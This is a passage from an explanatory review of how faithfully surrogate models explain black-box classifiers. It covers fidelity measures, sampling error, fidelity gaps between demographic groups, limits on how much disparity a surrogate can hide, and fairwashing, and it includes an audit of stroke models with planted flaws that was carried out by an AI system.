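For a local explanation, the relevant inputs are those close to the person's own. An auditor can use data from similar people or artificial variations on the person's data. Burger measures agreement with a "skill" score, which works like R² but lets the auditor choose which baseline predictor scores zero. His logistic surrogates had an average skill of 0.74 over their whole neighbourhoods but 0.26 close to the input they were meant to explain. At the input itself, their probabilities differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. These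 were deliberately hard cases, on the network's decision boundary, but applicants who narrowly miss a loan are also near a decision boundary. Good agreement for one applicant does not guarantee it for the next, so checking many local explanations takes many queries.

### Sampling error

An auditor who tests a surrogate on a sample gets only an estimate of its fidelity. For an observed agreement p on n randomly chosen cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

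±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the lender supplies a larger tree, and it agrees with the model on 95% of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, with a margin of error of ±1.4 percentage points. About 200 of those applicants belong to group B. If the tree also agrees with the model on 95% of them, the margin is ±3 points, so the tree's real fidelity for group B could be anywhere from 92% to 98%. The auditor would need to test 1,000 members of group B to reduce that margin to ±1.4 points.

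Even if the surrogate matches the model on every case in a sample, the true rate of disagreement could still be 0.3% for a sample of 1,000 and 1.5% for a sample of 200. These calculations assume that the provider did not have the sample when it built the surrogate. A provider that tries fifty trees on the auditor's sample and submits the best one will get an agreement rate that is too high.

The size of the smaller class limits the precision of balanced fidelity. Tredowicz and colleagues tested on 4,000 random photos, but they had only 64 photos that the classifier labeled as beagles and 56 that it labeled as school buses. One error on a beagle therefore changed the score by 0.78 points, and one on a school bus by 0.89, so a difference of about one point between two such surrogates could be due to a single photo.

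### How much disagreement to allow

Burger proposes no universal threshold, because the acceptable error depends on how people will use the explanation. Most builders accept some disagreement, but Müller and colleagues accept none on the recorded outputs. They take this standard from constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's philosophy of science, which holds that a theory must fit everything observed but need not be true of what nobody can observe. A surrogate that meets this standard is "empirically adequate". Even one mismatch in 10,000 would disqualify the lender's tree, which has 1,200.

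In a demonstration of the CoBoT algorithm, the black-box model was a neural network that sorts abalone, a shellfish, into three classes by age. CoBoT went through 4,177 of the network's outputs one at a time and revised the surrogate for 187 of them (4.5%), because the surrogate gave a wrong answer or none. The final surrogate had only 20 rules, each using at most three features. The small number of rules matters because a list of all 4,177 outputs would also be empirically adequate but would explain nothing.

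CoBoT's rules are less convenient than a tree, however, because an auditor can't use them to predict a decision without querying the model. To find the rule that applies to a new input, CoBoT first runs LIME to see which features matter for that input, and LIME queried the model on 5,000 variations each time. Adequacy also depends on which decisions are in the record. If the lender left out the 700 rejections that contradict its tree, the tree would come closer to being adequate without getting any better.

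Agreement on every possible input is an even stricter standard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that even deciding whether a given tree agrees with a given ensemble of trees on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. An auditor who can only query the model normally cannot establish such agreement, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

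### Fidelity to the model and accuracy about the world

A surrogate can match a model closely and still lack what makes the model perform well. Eshbaugh showed this with the "linearity score", λ(f), which is the R² of the best linear surrogate for a network f. A score near 1 means a linear formula reproduces almost everything the network does. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on a wavy curve, y = x·sin(x) plus noise. The network predicted y well (R² = 0.98), but its linearity score was about zero, so no linear explanation of it would be useful.

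The more interesting case was a network that predicts people's medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, which most people would consider high fidelity. Eshbaugh then compared three models with the actual costs:

| Model | R² against actual costs |
| --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

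The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, but it predicted costs worse than a linear model trained independently of the network. The network's advantage over simpler models came from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate did not reproduce.

The surrogate can still describe the network well, and an auditor who only wants to know how the network behaves can ignore the surrogate's accuracy. The result matters when someone uses a surrogate to judge whether a black-box model is justified. Suppose the lender argues that it needs a black-box model because a simple one would make more bad loans. The auditor can test that claim by comparing the black-box model with a simple model trained directly on repayment records, but not by measuring how well the surrogate tree predicts repayment.

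### A blinded test with planted flaws

Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models, which GPT-6 Astra carried out through queries alone, bears on whether a more faithful surrogate helps an auditor find faults. They used records of 19,435 patients from the International Stroke Trial, training their models on the patients who joined earlier and testing the surrogates on those who joined later. They trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes, which gave eight clean models. They then made three copies of each, one for each kind of planted flaw:

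- In eight copies, the model underestimated the risk of a subgroup, such as women with a particular visual deficit.
- In another eight, it reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as age.
- In the last eight, risk jumped or dropped at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

The subgroup errors and the jumps were one unit of log-odds, which changes the odds of death or disability by a factor of about 2.7.

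GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, using a prompt that did not mention planted flaws, and listed the problems separately from its surrogate formula. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first run and had a program apply them. They also saved all 1,219 tool calls and found no attempt to look inside a black-box model.

On average, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates differed from the models by 0.126 in log-odds (about 13% in the odds), compared with 0.186 (about 20%) for those the human analyst specified. GPT-6 Astra's surrogate was closer for 29 of the 32 models.

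| Kind of model | Mean difference, GPT-6 Astra | Mean difference, analyst | Flawed models that GPT-6 Astra identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.010 | 0.077 | 5 of 6 |
| Explainable boosting machine (mostly additive) | 0.085 | 0.155 | 6 of 6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.141 | 0.209 | 6 of 6 |
| Neural network | 0.269 | 0.302 | 6 of 6 |
| All | 0.126 | 0.186 | 23 of 24 |

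The experiment does not show that the more faithful surrogates exposed the flaws. Liu and Yang scored flaw detection from the list of problems, and nobody tested whether a reader could find the flaws in either set of surrogates. The results also don't suggest that higher fidelity helped find the flaws. GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, which was in a logistic regression, the kind of model it described most faithfully. It found every flaw in the neural networks, which it described least faithfully. The purpose-written script that found all 24 flaws did not produce a surrogate.

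The missed flaw was a reversed effect for visuospatial disorder, a problem with spatial perception. It shifted the predictions of 18% of patients by an average of 0.58, or about 0.10 when averaged over all patients. A surrogate that left out the reversal completely would have differed from the model by about that much on average. But the mean difference across the eight logistic models was 0.010, so it cannot have been much more than 0.08 for any one of them. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates for this model therefore probably contained at least part of the reversed effect, but GPT-6 Astra did not list it as a problem. Readers of a faithful surrogate, and even its author, can fail to recognise a fault it contains.

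A surrogate can also omit a serious fault and still get a high fidelity score. In one of the tree models, Liu and Yang reversed the effect of being unconscious. This changed the predictions for only 1% of patients, but by 3.85 on average, a factor of nearly 50 in the odds. Omitting this reversal would add only about 0.04 to a surrogate's mean difference, compared with a typical 0.141 for tree models. GPT-6 Astra reported the flaw in all three runs, but an auditor who saw only the fidelity score could not have told whether the surrogate included it.

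The 96% success rate is also less certain than it would be with 72 independent runs. The three runs on each model always agreed about its flaw, so Liu and Yang treat them as a single observation, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. Most of the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so the result may not extend to smaller or unexpected flaws. GPT-6 Astra also listed more problems per run for the clean models (17) than for the flawed ones (10), but when it found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed that flaw first.

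Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the models that doctors would not expect, then looked for them in the later patients. Of 601 such relationships in the clean models, 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Much of what a faithful description of a flexible model picks up is noise the model learned from its training data. An auditor of the lender should still report such a pattern, because the model applies it to real applicants, but should not take it as evidence about who repays.

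## Reproducing the model's differences between groups

The lender's two-split tree disagrees with the model on 1,200 applicants. An auditor comparing groups A and B needs to know which group each of these applicants belongs to, and whether the tree's decision is better or worse for them than the model's.

### Fairness preservation

Dai and colleagues proposed a definition in 2021. Let M be a measure of group fairness, such as the parity gap. A surrogate g preserves the fairness of the model f when

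|M(f) − M(g)| ≤ ε,

where both values come from the same inputs and ε is the error the auditor will accept. If ε is one point, a surrogate of the lender's model passes when its own parity gap is between 19 and 21 points. Dai and colleagues suggest no value for ε, so the auditor has to choose one, preferably before seeing the surrogate.

They also propose a version for changes of group membership. Let x′ be the applicant x with only the group label changed. The surrogate should then satisfy

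g(x) − g(x′) ≈ f(x) − f(x′).

Suppose the lender's model used the group label and scored an applicant 0.62 as a member of A and 0.50 as a member of B. The surrogate's output should also fall by about 0.12 when the label changes from A to B. There is no settled way to measure this match, particularly when the explanation is a list of weights rather than a single number.

A surrogate can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If the model doesn't use the group label, changing the label doesn't change the model's output, and any surrogate that doesn't use it either passes the second test. That surrogate could still fail the first test, for example with a parity gap of 5 points when the model's is 20.

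### Local explanations

Both definitions require that the auditor can run g on a whole population. With LIME, the auditor has 10,000 small models, one per applicant, and has to decide which inputs to give each one.

Running each surrogate only on the applicant it explains, then pooling the 10,000 predictions to compare approval rates by group, is a weak test because a local surrogate can easily match the model at a single point. SHAP's contributions add up to the model's exact output by definition, so the pooled gap in scores is the model's own gap. The auditor does not learn whether a reader of the explanations would notice that gap.

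Dai and colleagues suggest calculating the measure inside each neighbourhood, on the artificial applicants that LIME generates. These applicants have no true outcomes, so only the parity gap can be calculated. If the group label is not among the inputs, they have no group either, and even the parity gap can't be calculated.

The neighbourhood may also differ from the real population, and *P2NIA* (2025) includes a theorem on how much this can distort the measured parity gap. In the worst case, the error is as large as the difference between the two populations. For example, suppose a model ignores group for applicants with long credit histories and decides entirely by group for the rest. Its parity gap equals the share of applicants with short histories, provided that share is the same in both groups. If that share is 10% among real applicants and 30% in the auditor's sample, the measured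 gap is 30 points instead of 10. Burger recommends reporting the average fit over a neighbourhood, the fit at the explained input, and the fit in any region that matters for the explanation's use. An auditor could report the parity gap in the same way.

### One boundary for two groups

A surrogate can fail to reproduce a difference between groups even when nobody intends it to. In an artificial example from Dai and colleagues, the black-box model gives a positive prediction for majority members when a feature x₁ exceeds 5, and for minority members when x₁ exceeds 6. The minority is 27% of the population.

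If the groups were the same size, the best single boundary would be at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. LIME put the boundary close to 5, the majority's threshold, because the fitting procedure counts every mistake equally and the minority was only 27% of the total. The surrogate therefore accepts minority members whose x₁ is between 5 and 6, all of whom the model rejects. If x₁ has the same distribution in both groups, a single boundary shows no parity gap.

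Dai and colleagues suggest that a richer class of surrogate, such as a shallow tree, might avoid the problem. A linear surrogate could avoid it too if it gave group membership a weight. With group coded as 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, the rule "x₁ + group > 6" reproduces both thresholds exactly. A surrogate that omits the group label, whether by design or because of a cap on the number of features, can't do this unless other features reveal the group.

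### Signed errors

The signed error on an applicant is the surrogate's output minus the model's, e(x) = g(x) − f(x). With decisions coded as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, it is +1 when only the surrogate approves, −1 when only the model does, and 0 when they agree. Within group A,

average of g = average of f + average of e,

and the same holds within group B. Subtracting the equation for B from the one for A gives

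gap of g − gap of f = (average of e in A) − (average of e in B).

The surrogate's parity gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups' mean signed errors. Balagopalan and colleagues proved this in 2022 for surrogates trained to imitate the model closely, but the algebra holds for any surrogate. It also holds for scores, where the gap is between the groups' average scores. For equal opportunity, the averages cover only people who would repay.

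Suppose the lender supplies a larger tree that gets 5% of the model's approvals and 5% of its rejections wrong, in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved by the model | 4,000 of 8,000 (50%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) |
| Approvals the tree misses | 200 | 30 |
| Rejections the tree turns into approvals | 200 | 70 |
| Approved by the tree | 4,000 (50%) | 640 (32%) |
| Agreement with the model | 95% | 95% |
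| Mean signed error | 0 | +0.02 |

The gap between the two groups' approval rates is 18 percentage points in the tree and 20 in the model, although the tree agrees with the model equally often in both groups. The model approves half the applicants in A, so the tree's errors there cancel out. In B the model rejects more applicants than it approves, so the tree turns more rejections into approvals than approvals into rejections. If the tree reverses a fraction r of the model's approvals and the same fraction of its rejections in both groups, its gap is (1 − 2r) times the model's.

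The original two-split tree does much worse. Suppose 800 of the 4,800 people in its approving leaf belong to B, and the model approves 490 of them and another 110 members of B outside that leaf.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved by the model only | 390 | 110 |
| Approved by the tree only | 390 | 310 |
| Approved by the tree | 4,000 (50%) | 800 (40%) |
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 79% |
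| Mean signed error | 0 | +0.10 |

A tree with 88% overall agreement would show only half of the real gap. Its simplicity may also reassure readers. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which students thought simplified tree explanations were fairer than explanations of a complex model, even though the decisions were equally biased.

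Unequal agreement doesn't always distort the parity gap. A surrogate could match the model on everyone in A, reject 200 members of B whom the model approves, and approve 200 whom it rejects. Agreement would be 100% in A and 80% in B, but the gap would still be 20 points.

The identity is useful when the auditor can run the surrogate on all 10,000 applicants but has the model's decisions for only 500 of them. The larger tree gives a gap of 18 points. The auditor estimates each group's mean signed error from the 500 and subtracts the difference between the groups, about −2 points, to get 20. Most signed errors are zero, so they vary less than the decisions do. The 95% margin of error is about 5 points, compared with 10 if the auditor used only the 500 decisions. The sample has to be random, and the provider must not have fitted the tree to it.

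### Fidelity gaps on real data

The fidelity gap is the difference in output fidelity between groups, or between one group and the average. Balagopalan and colleagues measured it on four datasets: Adult (predicting an income above $50,000), LSAC (passing the bar exam), MIMIC (dying in intensive care) and a set of recidivism records. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network as black-box models, without giving them the group label. They explained both models with LIME, SHAP, a generalized additive model and a sparse decision tree, and tested the explanations on records they had not used for training.

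In each cell below, the first number is the gap between groups in agreement and the second is the gap in mean signed error, both in percentage points. LSAC has five racial groups, so its figures are averages over all pairs of groups.

| Dataset and groups | Black-box model | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, sex | Logistic regression | 2.4 / 1.9 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 4.5 / 1.1 |
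| Adult, sex | Neural network | 20.6 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 0.3 | 3.4 / 0.5 |
| LSAC, race | Logistic regression | 1.5 / 1.5 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 2.8 / 1.8 |
| LSAC, race | Neural network | 12.2 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.9 | 7.4 / 4.9 |
| MIMIC, sex | Logistic regression | 1.1 / 2.0 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 1.2 / 1.9 |
| MIMIC, sex | Neural network | 1.4 / 1.7 | 2.2 / 0.9 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Recidivism, race | Logistic regression | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 1.2 |
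| Recidivism, race | Neural network | 2.4 / 1.1 | 0.6 / 1.1 | 2.3 / 1.4 |

Many of the gaps are small, and the largest occur with neural networks. The two numbers in a cell are often only weakly related. For the recidivism logistic regression, the tree's rate of agreement with the model differed by only 0.1 points between the two racial groups, but its mean signed error differed by 1.2 points.

LIME on the Adult network appears to show the opposite pattern, with a large gap between groups in agreement (20.6) and almost none in signed error (0.8), but the two figures measure different things. Because LIME imitates scores, the 0.8 refers to average scores, while the 20.6 refers to decisions after a cut-off at 0.5. The 0.8 therefore doesn't show that LIME would have reproduced the difference in the rates of positive decisions.

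The signed-error gaps are also absolute values, so a reader can't tell from them whether a surrogate understated or overstated the model's disparity. Their importance depends on the disparity the auditor is measuring. The Adult models had parity gaps of 16 to 18 points, so an error of one point hardly matters. The MIMIC models had parity gaps of only 1.4 to 2.0 points, about as large as the trees' errors.

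The same study reports how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below the average. This shortfall ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 points for LIME and from 0.0 to 13.5 for the global surrogates. It can be small even when the gap between groups is large, because a large worst-served group pulls the average down. For LIME on the Adult network, the shortfall was 6.9 points, a third of the 20.6-point gap between the sexes. This ratio implies that the worse-served group makes up two-thirds of the data, and in Adult that group is men. The largest group had the lowest fidelity in seven of the 16 combinations of dataset, black-box model and global surrogate, so an auditor who checks only the smallest group could miss the problem.

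SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every feature, because its sums then matched the model's scores exactly in every group. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to fewer features, which makes explanations easier to read, significant gaps appeared. The earlier SHAP example suggests why. An explanation that showed only the applicant's debts would imply a score of 0.46 − 0.25 = 0.21, but the model's score for her was 0.06. If members of B tend to live in postcodes that lower the model's score, leaving out postcode raises their implied scores more than those of A. LIME's gaps also grew as the number of features fell.

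LIME's gaps nearly vanished when the neighbourhood was extremely wide. The artificial points were so far away that they carried almost no weight, so the surrogate matched the model at the explained input regardless of how well it matched elsewhere. A provider could therefore report a tiny fidelity gap for an explanation that describes the model only at a single point.

To estimate the harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction and an explanation of it. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. They estimate that over 200 of roughly 60,000 US applicants a year could get a wrong decision as a result. This is a rough guess because they based the officer's behaviour on a study of people judging beer reviews and assumed that a poor explanation changes the chance of a correct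 decision by about three points.

### Tests with other measures and models

These experiments from 2022 used small models and tabular data. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested six explanation methods on three other datasets with a different measure of fidelity. They added a little noise to every feature outside an explanation's top five and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change means the explanation left out something important. The result differed significantly between groups in 11 of the 36 combinations of method, dataset and model, when chance alone would produce about two. Seven of the 11 involved neural networks. SHAP's results differed significantly between groups in three of its six combinations, despite its perfect score for output agreement.

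*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) examined five language models, the largest with about 355 million parameters, using six explanation methods that score the importance of each word. Some of the data were sentence pairs that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". The study assessed the explanations in seven ways, including how much the model's output changes when the words scored as important are removed. Explanation quality differed significantly by gender in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations, and the difference was considerable in 54.8%.

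Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the models from scratch on balanced sentence pairs, and the differences remained, so biased training data can't be the whole cause. They conclude that the explanation methods contribute. But the task in those pairs was to identify the gender, which forces a model to treat the two versions differently. The methods also often favoured the same gender for a given model, which suggests that the model largely determines which gender they favour. Differences were less common in recidivism records, where gender matters less to the task. None of these measures compares a surrogate's outputs with the model's, so the 72.4% doesn't measure how often fairness preservation fails.

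*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested more directly whether a surrogate preserves differences between groups. It trained a language model, BERT, to imitate the scores of HateBERT, a model that detects abusive text. It measured fairness as the difference in AUC between groups, where AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The surrogate's disparity matched HateBERT's only after about 500 to 750 queries. With fewer queries, the direction of the disparity was often right but its size was badly wrong. The surrogate learned to match scores on average before it learned to rank examples correctly within each group. The paper's audit method therefore doesn't use the surrogate to estimate disparity. Auditors should be similarly cautious about any surrogate built from a few hundred queries.

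### Causes of fidelity gaps

A surrogate has fewer examples to learn from in a small group, which may be why its fidelity differs between groups. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested this and three other possible causes in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups, trained logistic regressions and neural networks on the data, and measured how much LIME's agreement with the models differed between the groups.

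Scarcity mattered little. When the network did not use the group label, the fidelity gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. The other causes had larger effects on the networks:

- Covariate shift means that the training data cover a different range of people from the test data. The researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group with low values of one feature. When only 20% of the range overlapped, the gap was 4.46 points for a network that used the group label, compared with 0.18 at full overlap.
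- Concept shift means that a feature predicts the outcome differently in each group. As it went from moderate to high, the gap grew from 3.70 to 27.63 points for a network without the group label, and from 1.47 to 5.92 for one with it.
- An omitted variable is one that affects the outcome but is missing from the model's inputs. As its effect tripled, the gap grew from 0.27 to 1.55 points.

Concept shift resembles the example with two thresholds, since the network learns a different rule for each group and LIME has to summarise both with a straight line. Removing the group label made things worse, probably because the network could still infer the group, which the two remaining features together nearly reveal in the simulation. The network can then still apply two rules, but the boundary between them is a complicated function of those features, and LIME has no group label to weight. For logistic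 regressions, which can't learn such rules, the gap stayed below one point.

Removing the group attribute from the network's inputs increased the fidelity gap in the simulation but reduced it on the real Adult data, from 7.8 to 6.7 points for gender and from 8.3 to 7.0 for nationality. Mhasawade and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the more complicated relationships in the real data. Their simulation shows that these mechanisms can produce fidelity gaps, but an auditor who finds a gap can't assume that one of them caused it.

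Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the MIMIC models on ten features that carried almost no information about sex, and the gap in agreement for global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. However, these models predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so high agreement was easy to achieve. A measure based on ranking still showed gaps of up to 6.6 points for trees.

### Repairs to the fitting procedure

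Dai and colleagues' proposal in 2021 was to add a penalty to LIME's objective:

disagreement + λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × |parity gap of f − parity gap of g|.

The researchers tested the method on COMPAS data with a neural network as the black-box model, and calculated the gaps on LIME's artificial points. The results were promising, but they offered the method to start a discussion, not as a finished solution.

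The signed-error identity shows a weakness of any such penalty. The penalty is lowest when the groups' mean errors are equal, and a surrogate can equalise them by making new mistakes. The lender's larger tree approves 640 members of B, 40 more than the model does. It could restore the 20-point gap by correcting 40 of its 70 wrong approvals, which would raise agreement in B to 97%, or by rejecting 40 people whom the model approves, which would lower agreement to 93%. The penalty would be the same in both cases, and only the disagreement term would be lower for the first.

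Balagopalan and colleagues reweighted the points used to fit LIME surrogates with a method called Just Train Twice, which fits each surrogate twice and gives extra weight in the second fit to the points that the first misclassified. The method needs no group labels, so it can be used on LIME's artificial points, which have none. With neural networks as the black-box models, it reduced the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets but had no effect on the recidivism data. Gaps of one to two points remained in some cases, including on the Adult dataset.

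For trees, they tried rebalancing by copying records from smaller groups until all groups were equally large. This produced no consistent improvement, and it substantially widened the gap for the MIMIC logistic regression. The weak effect of sample size in the later simulations fits this result. Copying records changes which splits a tree chooses, but a tree with too few splits to represent both groups' rules still has too few. Neither reweighting nor rebalancing had much effect on overall fidelity.

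Changing the black-box model can also narrow the gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues trained fairer networks, and on LSAC the tree's gap in agreement fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the tree's gap on the ranking measure rose from 5.8 to 7.0, and the network became much worse at predicting who would pass the bar. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) retrains a language model so that its explanations match the reasons people give. This narrowed the differences between groups in how well the two matched, but an explanation can match human reasons without being faithful to the model. Both methods also produce a different model from the one that made the decisions under audit.

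An auditor who cares about average scores can reproduce the gap between groups exactly by using a linear surrogate fitted by ordinary least squares, with a constant and a term for group membership. The surrogate's mean signed error is zero in each group on the data used to fit it, so by the identity it matches the gap in average scores on those data. This would be true even if group membership were its only input and it gave every member of A one score and every member of B another. An auditor therefore has to require output fidelity within each group as well as a matching gap. The added term also makes group membership appear to be a reason for the score, even when it is not an input to the model.

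## When a surrogate agrees with the model but understates its disparity

Suppose the lender submits a third tree that matches the model on 9,600 of the 10,000 applicants. Its fidelity is 96%, higher than that of the two-split tree (88%) or the larger tree (95%). But the 400 applicants on whom they disagree are all in group B, and the model rejects them while the tree approves them. The tree therefore approves 1,000 of the 2,000 people in B, or 50%, the same rate as in A. It doesn't show the model's 20-point gap, and it agrees with the model on only 80% of B.

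### How much disparity a given fidelity can hide

A surrogate's parity gap differs from the model's by the difference between the groups' mean signed errors. Within a group, the mean signed error can't be larger than the share of people on whom the surrogate and the model disagree, and it is that large only if every disagreement goes in the same direction. If d_A and d_B are the two groups' disagreement rates, then

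|gap of g − gap of f| ≤ d_A + d_B.

Providers often report only overall fidelity. If q_A and q_B are the groups' shares of the population, and q is the smaller of the two, then

1 − fidelity = q_A × d_A + q_B × d_B ≥ q × (d_A + d_B).

Dividing by q and combining the two lines gives

|gap of g − gap of f| ≤ (1 − fidelity) / q.

Yan and Zhang (2022) prove this limit in *Active Fairness Auditing*. For the lender, q is 0.2, so each percentage point of disagreement can hide five percentage points of disparity.

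| Fidelity | Disagreements | Largest possible error in the gap | Smallest gap the surrogate could show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.8% | 20 | 1 point | 19 points |
| 99% | 100 | 5 points | 15 points |
| 98% | 200 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 96% | 400 | 20 points | 0 |
| 88% | 1,200 | 60 points | 40 points in favour of B |

To guarantee the gap to within one point using fidelity alone, an auditor would have to require 99.8% fidelity, which few readable trees will reach. The size of the smaller group matters as much as the fidelity. If A and B were equally large, a surrogate with 96% fidelity could misstate the gap by at most 8 points. If B had only 400 members, the same surrogate could disagree with the model on all of them.

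A theorem about fair classifiers gives the same limit. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that if a classifier has no parity gap between two groups, its error rates in those groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, the shares of people with a positive true outcome. In an audit, the model's decisions take the place of the true outcomes. A surrogate that shows no gap must therefore disagree with the lender's model at rates that add up to at least 20 points across the two groups, so it must be wrong about at least 10% of one group. Overall fidelity suffers least if all the errors fall in the smaller group, so a surrogate can show no gap only if its fidelity is 96% or lower. Zhao and Gordon also note that a classifier's overall error can be small while its error on the minority is large.

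An auditor who knows the fidelity in each group can set a tighter limit on the surrogate's error in the gap. The two-split tree disagrees with the model on 9.75% of A and 21% of B, so it can misstate the gap by at most about 31 points. If the auditor knew only the overall fidelity of 88%, the limit would be 60 points. The actual error was 10 points because many of the tree's mistakes cancelled out.

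A surrogate can agree with the model equally often in both groups and still be badly wrong about the disparity, so an auditor who checks only for a fidelity gap can miss the error. Suppose a surrogate rejects 800 members of A whom the model approves, and approves 200 members of B whom the model rejects. It agrees with the model on 90% of each group and approves 40% of each, so it shows no gap, although the model approves 50% of A and 30% of B.

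Yan and Zhang mention the limit because it guarantees that a sufficiently faithful surrogate has nearly the right gap. An auditor who estimates the gap from a random sample needs about four times as many queries to halve the error. If the model is linear and the inputs are suitably distributed, an auditor who chooses queries well can instead learn the model itself, and each halving of the error adds only a fixed number of queries. This works only when the auditor knows what class of model the provider uses.

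### Fairwashing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title term to mean creating a false impression that a machine-learning model respects ethical values. The lender's third tree would be an example if the lender had chosen it because it didn't show the gap.

The limit is only what some surrogate could hide, and a small, readable model might be unable to make its mistakes where they would suit a provider. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this on four datasets with four kinds of black-box model, including neural networks and random forests. They measured unfairness by the parity gap, equal opportunity, equalized odds, and the difference in false-positive rates. For every combination of model and measure, they found a logistic regression that was less than half as unfair as the model. The last column below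 gives the fidelity that these surrogates exceeded.

| Dataset and groups | Prediction | Models' parity gaps | Fidelity of surrogates less than half as unfair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income, sex | Income above $50,000 | 16 to 17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank Marketing, age | Customer accepts an offer | 9 to 10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS, race | Reoffending within two years | 24 to 28 points | Above 81% |
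| Default Credit, sex | Missed card payment | 2 to 3 points | Above 90% |

The Default Credit result matters least, because halving a gap of 3 points understates it by only 1.5. On Adult Income, the surrogates understated the gap by about 8 points. Women make up roughly a third of that dataset, so by the limit a surrogate could understate the gap by that much while disagreeing with the model on less than 3% of people. A logistic regression with 92% fidelity disagrees on 8%, so its ordinary inaccuracy is more than enough to allow an understatement of this size.

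An auditor might reject the COMPAS surrogates because they agree with the model on only 81% of cases. But the surrogates that Aïvodji and colleagues fitted without regard to fairness were only slightly more faithful, so a provider could truthfully reply that no logistic regression does much better.

Testing the surrogate on new people did not expose the problem either. Aïvodji and colleagues fitted each surrogate to about a sixth of the records, representing the people demanding an explanation, and tested it on another sixth. Fidelity and unfairness were similar in both. A surrogate can understate a gap through a rule that applies to everyone, not just through coincidences in its training data. If the lender's third tree approves people in B because of a feature many of them share, it will do the same for next month's applicants. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that an auditor who looks for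 a drop in fidelity would catch only a fraction of such surrogates.

They also checked whether a surrogate made for one model would pass as an explanation of another, as might happen when a provider updates its model and keeps the old explanation. In one case on Adult Income, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model. This example is better evidence about fidelity than about deception, because the surrogate's difference in false-positive rates was capped at 5 points and the models' own differences were only 6 points.

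### The range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates

Many surrogates can have similar fidelity but different gaps, so a single surrogate's gap may depend heavily on which one the provider picked. To measure this, Aïvodji and colleagues propose fixing a class of surrogates and a minimum fidelity, then computing the smallest and largest unfairness among surrogates in the class that meet the minimum. If the range lies close to the model's own unfairness, the provider has little to gain by picking a favorable surrogate. If the range extends to zero, a low figure from the provider's surrogate is poor evidence that the model is fair.

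For the lender, the widest possible range at 96% fidelity is 0 to 40 points. A tree with only a few splits can't produce every pattern of errors, so its range will be narrower. Suppose an auditor finds that trees with up to five splits and at least 90% fidelity show gaps from 6 to 23 points. If the lender's five-split tree shows a gap of 7 points, the auditor should treat that figure as one of many the lender could have reported.

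On real data, the range for logistic regressions that imitated a neural network was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS. This fits the earlier results, in which surrogates could look fair at a higher fidelity on Adult Income.

The computed range can be too narrow. Counting a surrogate's mistakes exactly makes the search difficult, so most methods minimise a smoother quantity, such as the logistic loss. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, argue that such methods tend to underestimate the range. (A Rashomon set is the set of models in a class that perform almost as well as the best one.) Their criticism includes the method that Aïvodji and colleagues used in 2021, so surrogates may have been able to look fairer than that method showed.

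Langlade and colleagues count mistakes exactly and obtain a provable minimum and maximum. Their models predict real outcomes, but the same search could be run on surrogates, which predict a black-box model's outputs. One experiment used scoring systems, which add up small whole-number points for each feature, to predict whether Taiwanese cardholders would default. The table gives the rate at which the models predict default for men minus the rate for women.

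| Size limit | Allowed loss of accuracy | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 non-zero weights | 1% | −16.0 points | +5.9 points |
| 15 non-zero weights | 5% | −18.5 points | +7.7 points |
| 9 non-zero weights | 5% | −9.8 points | −1.7 points |

The accuracy percentages are on a scale where 0% is the best model and 100% is a model that always predicts the more common outcome. Each figure is an average over five samples of 500 people, and the results varied considerably between samples.

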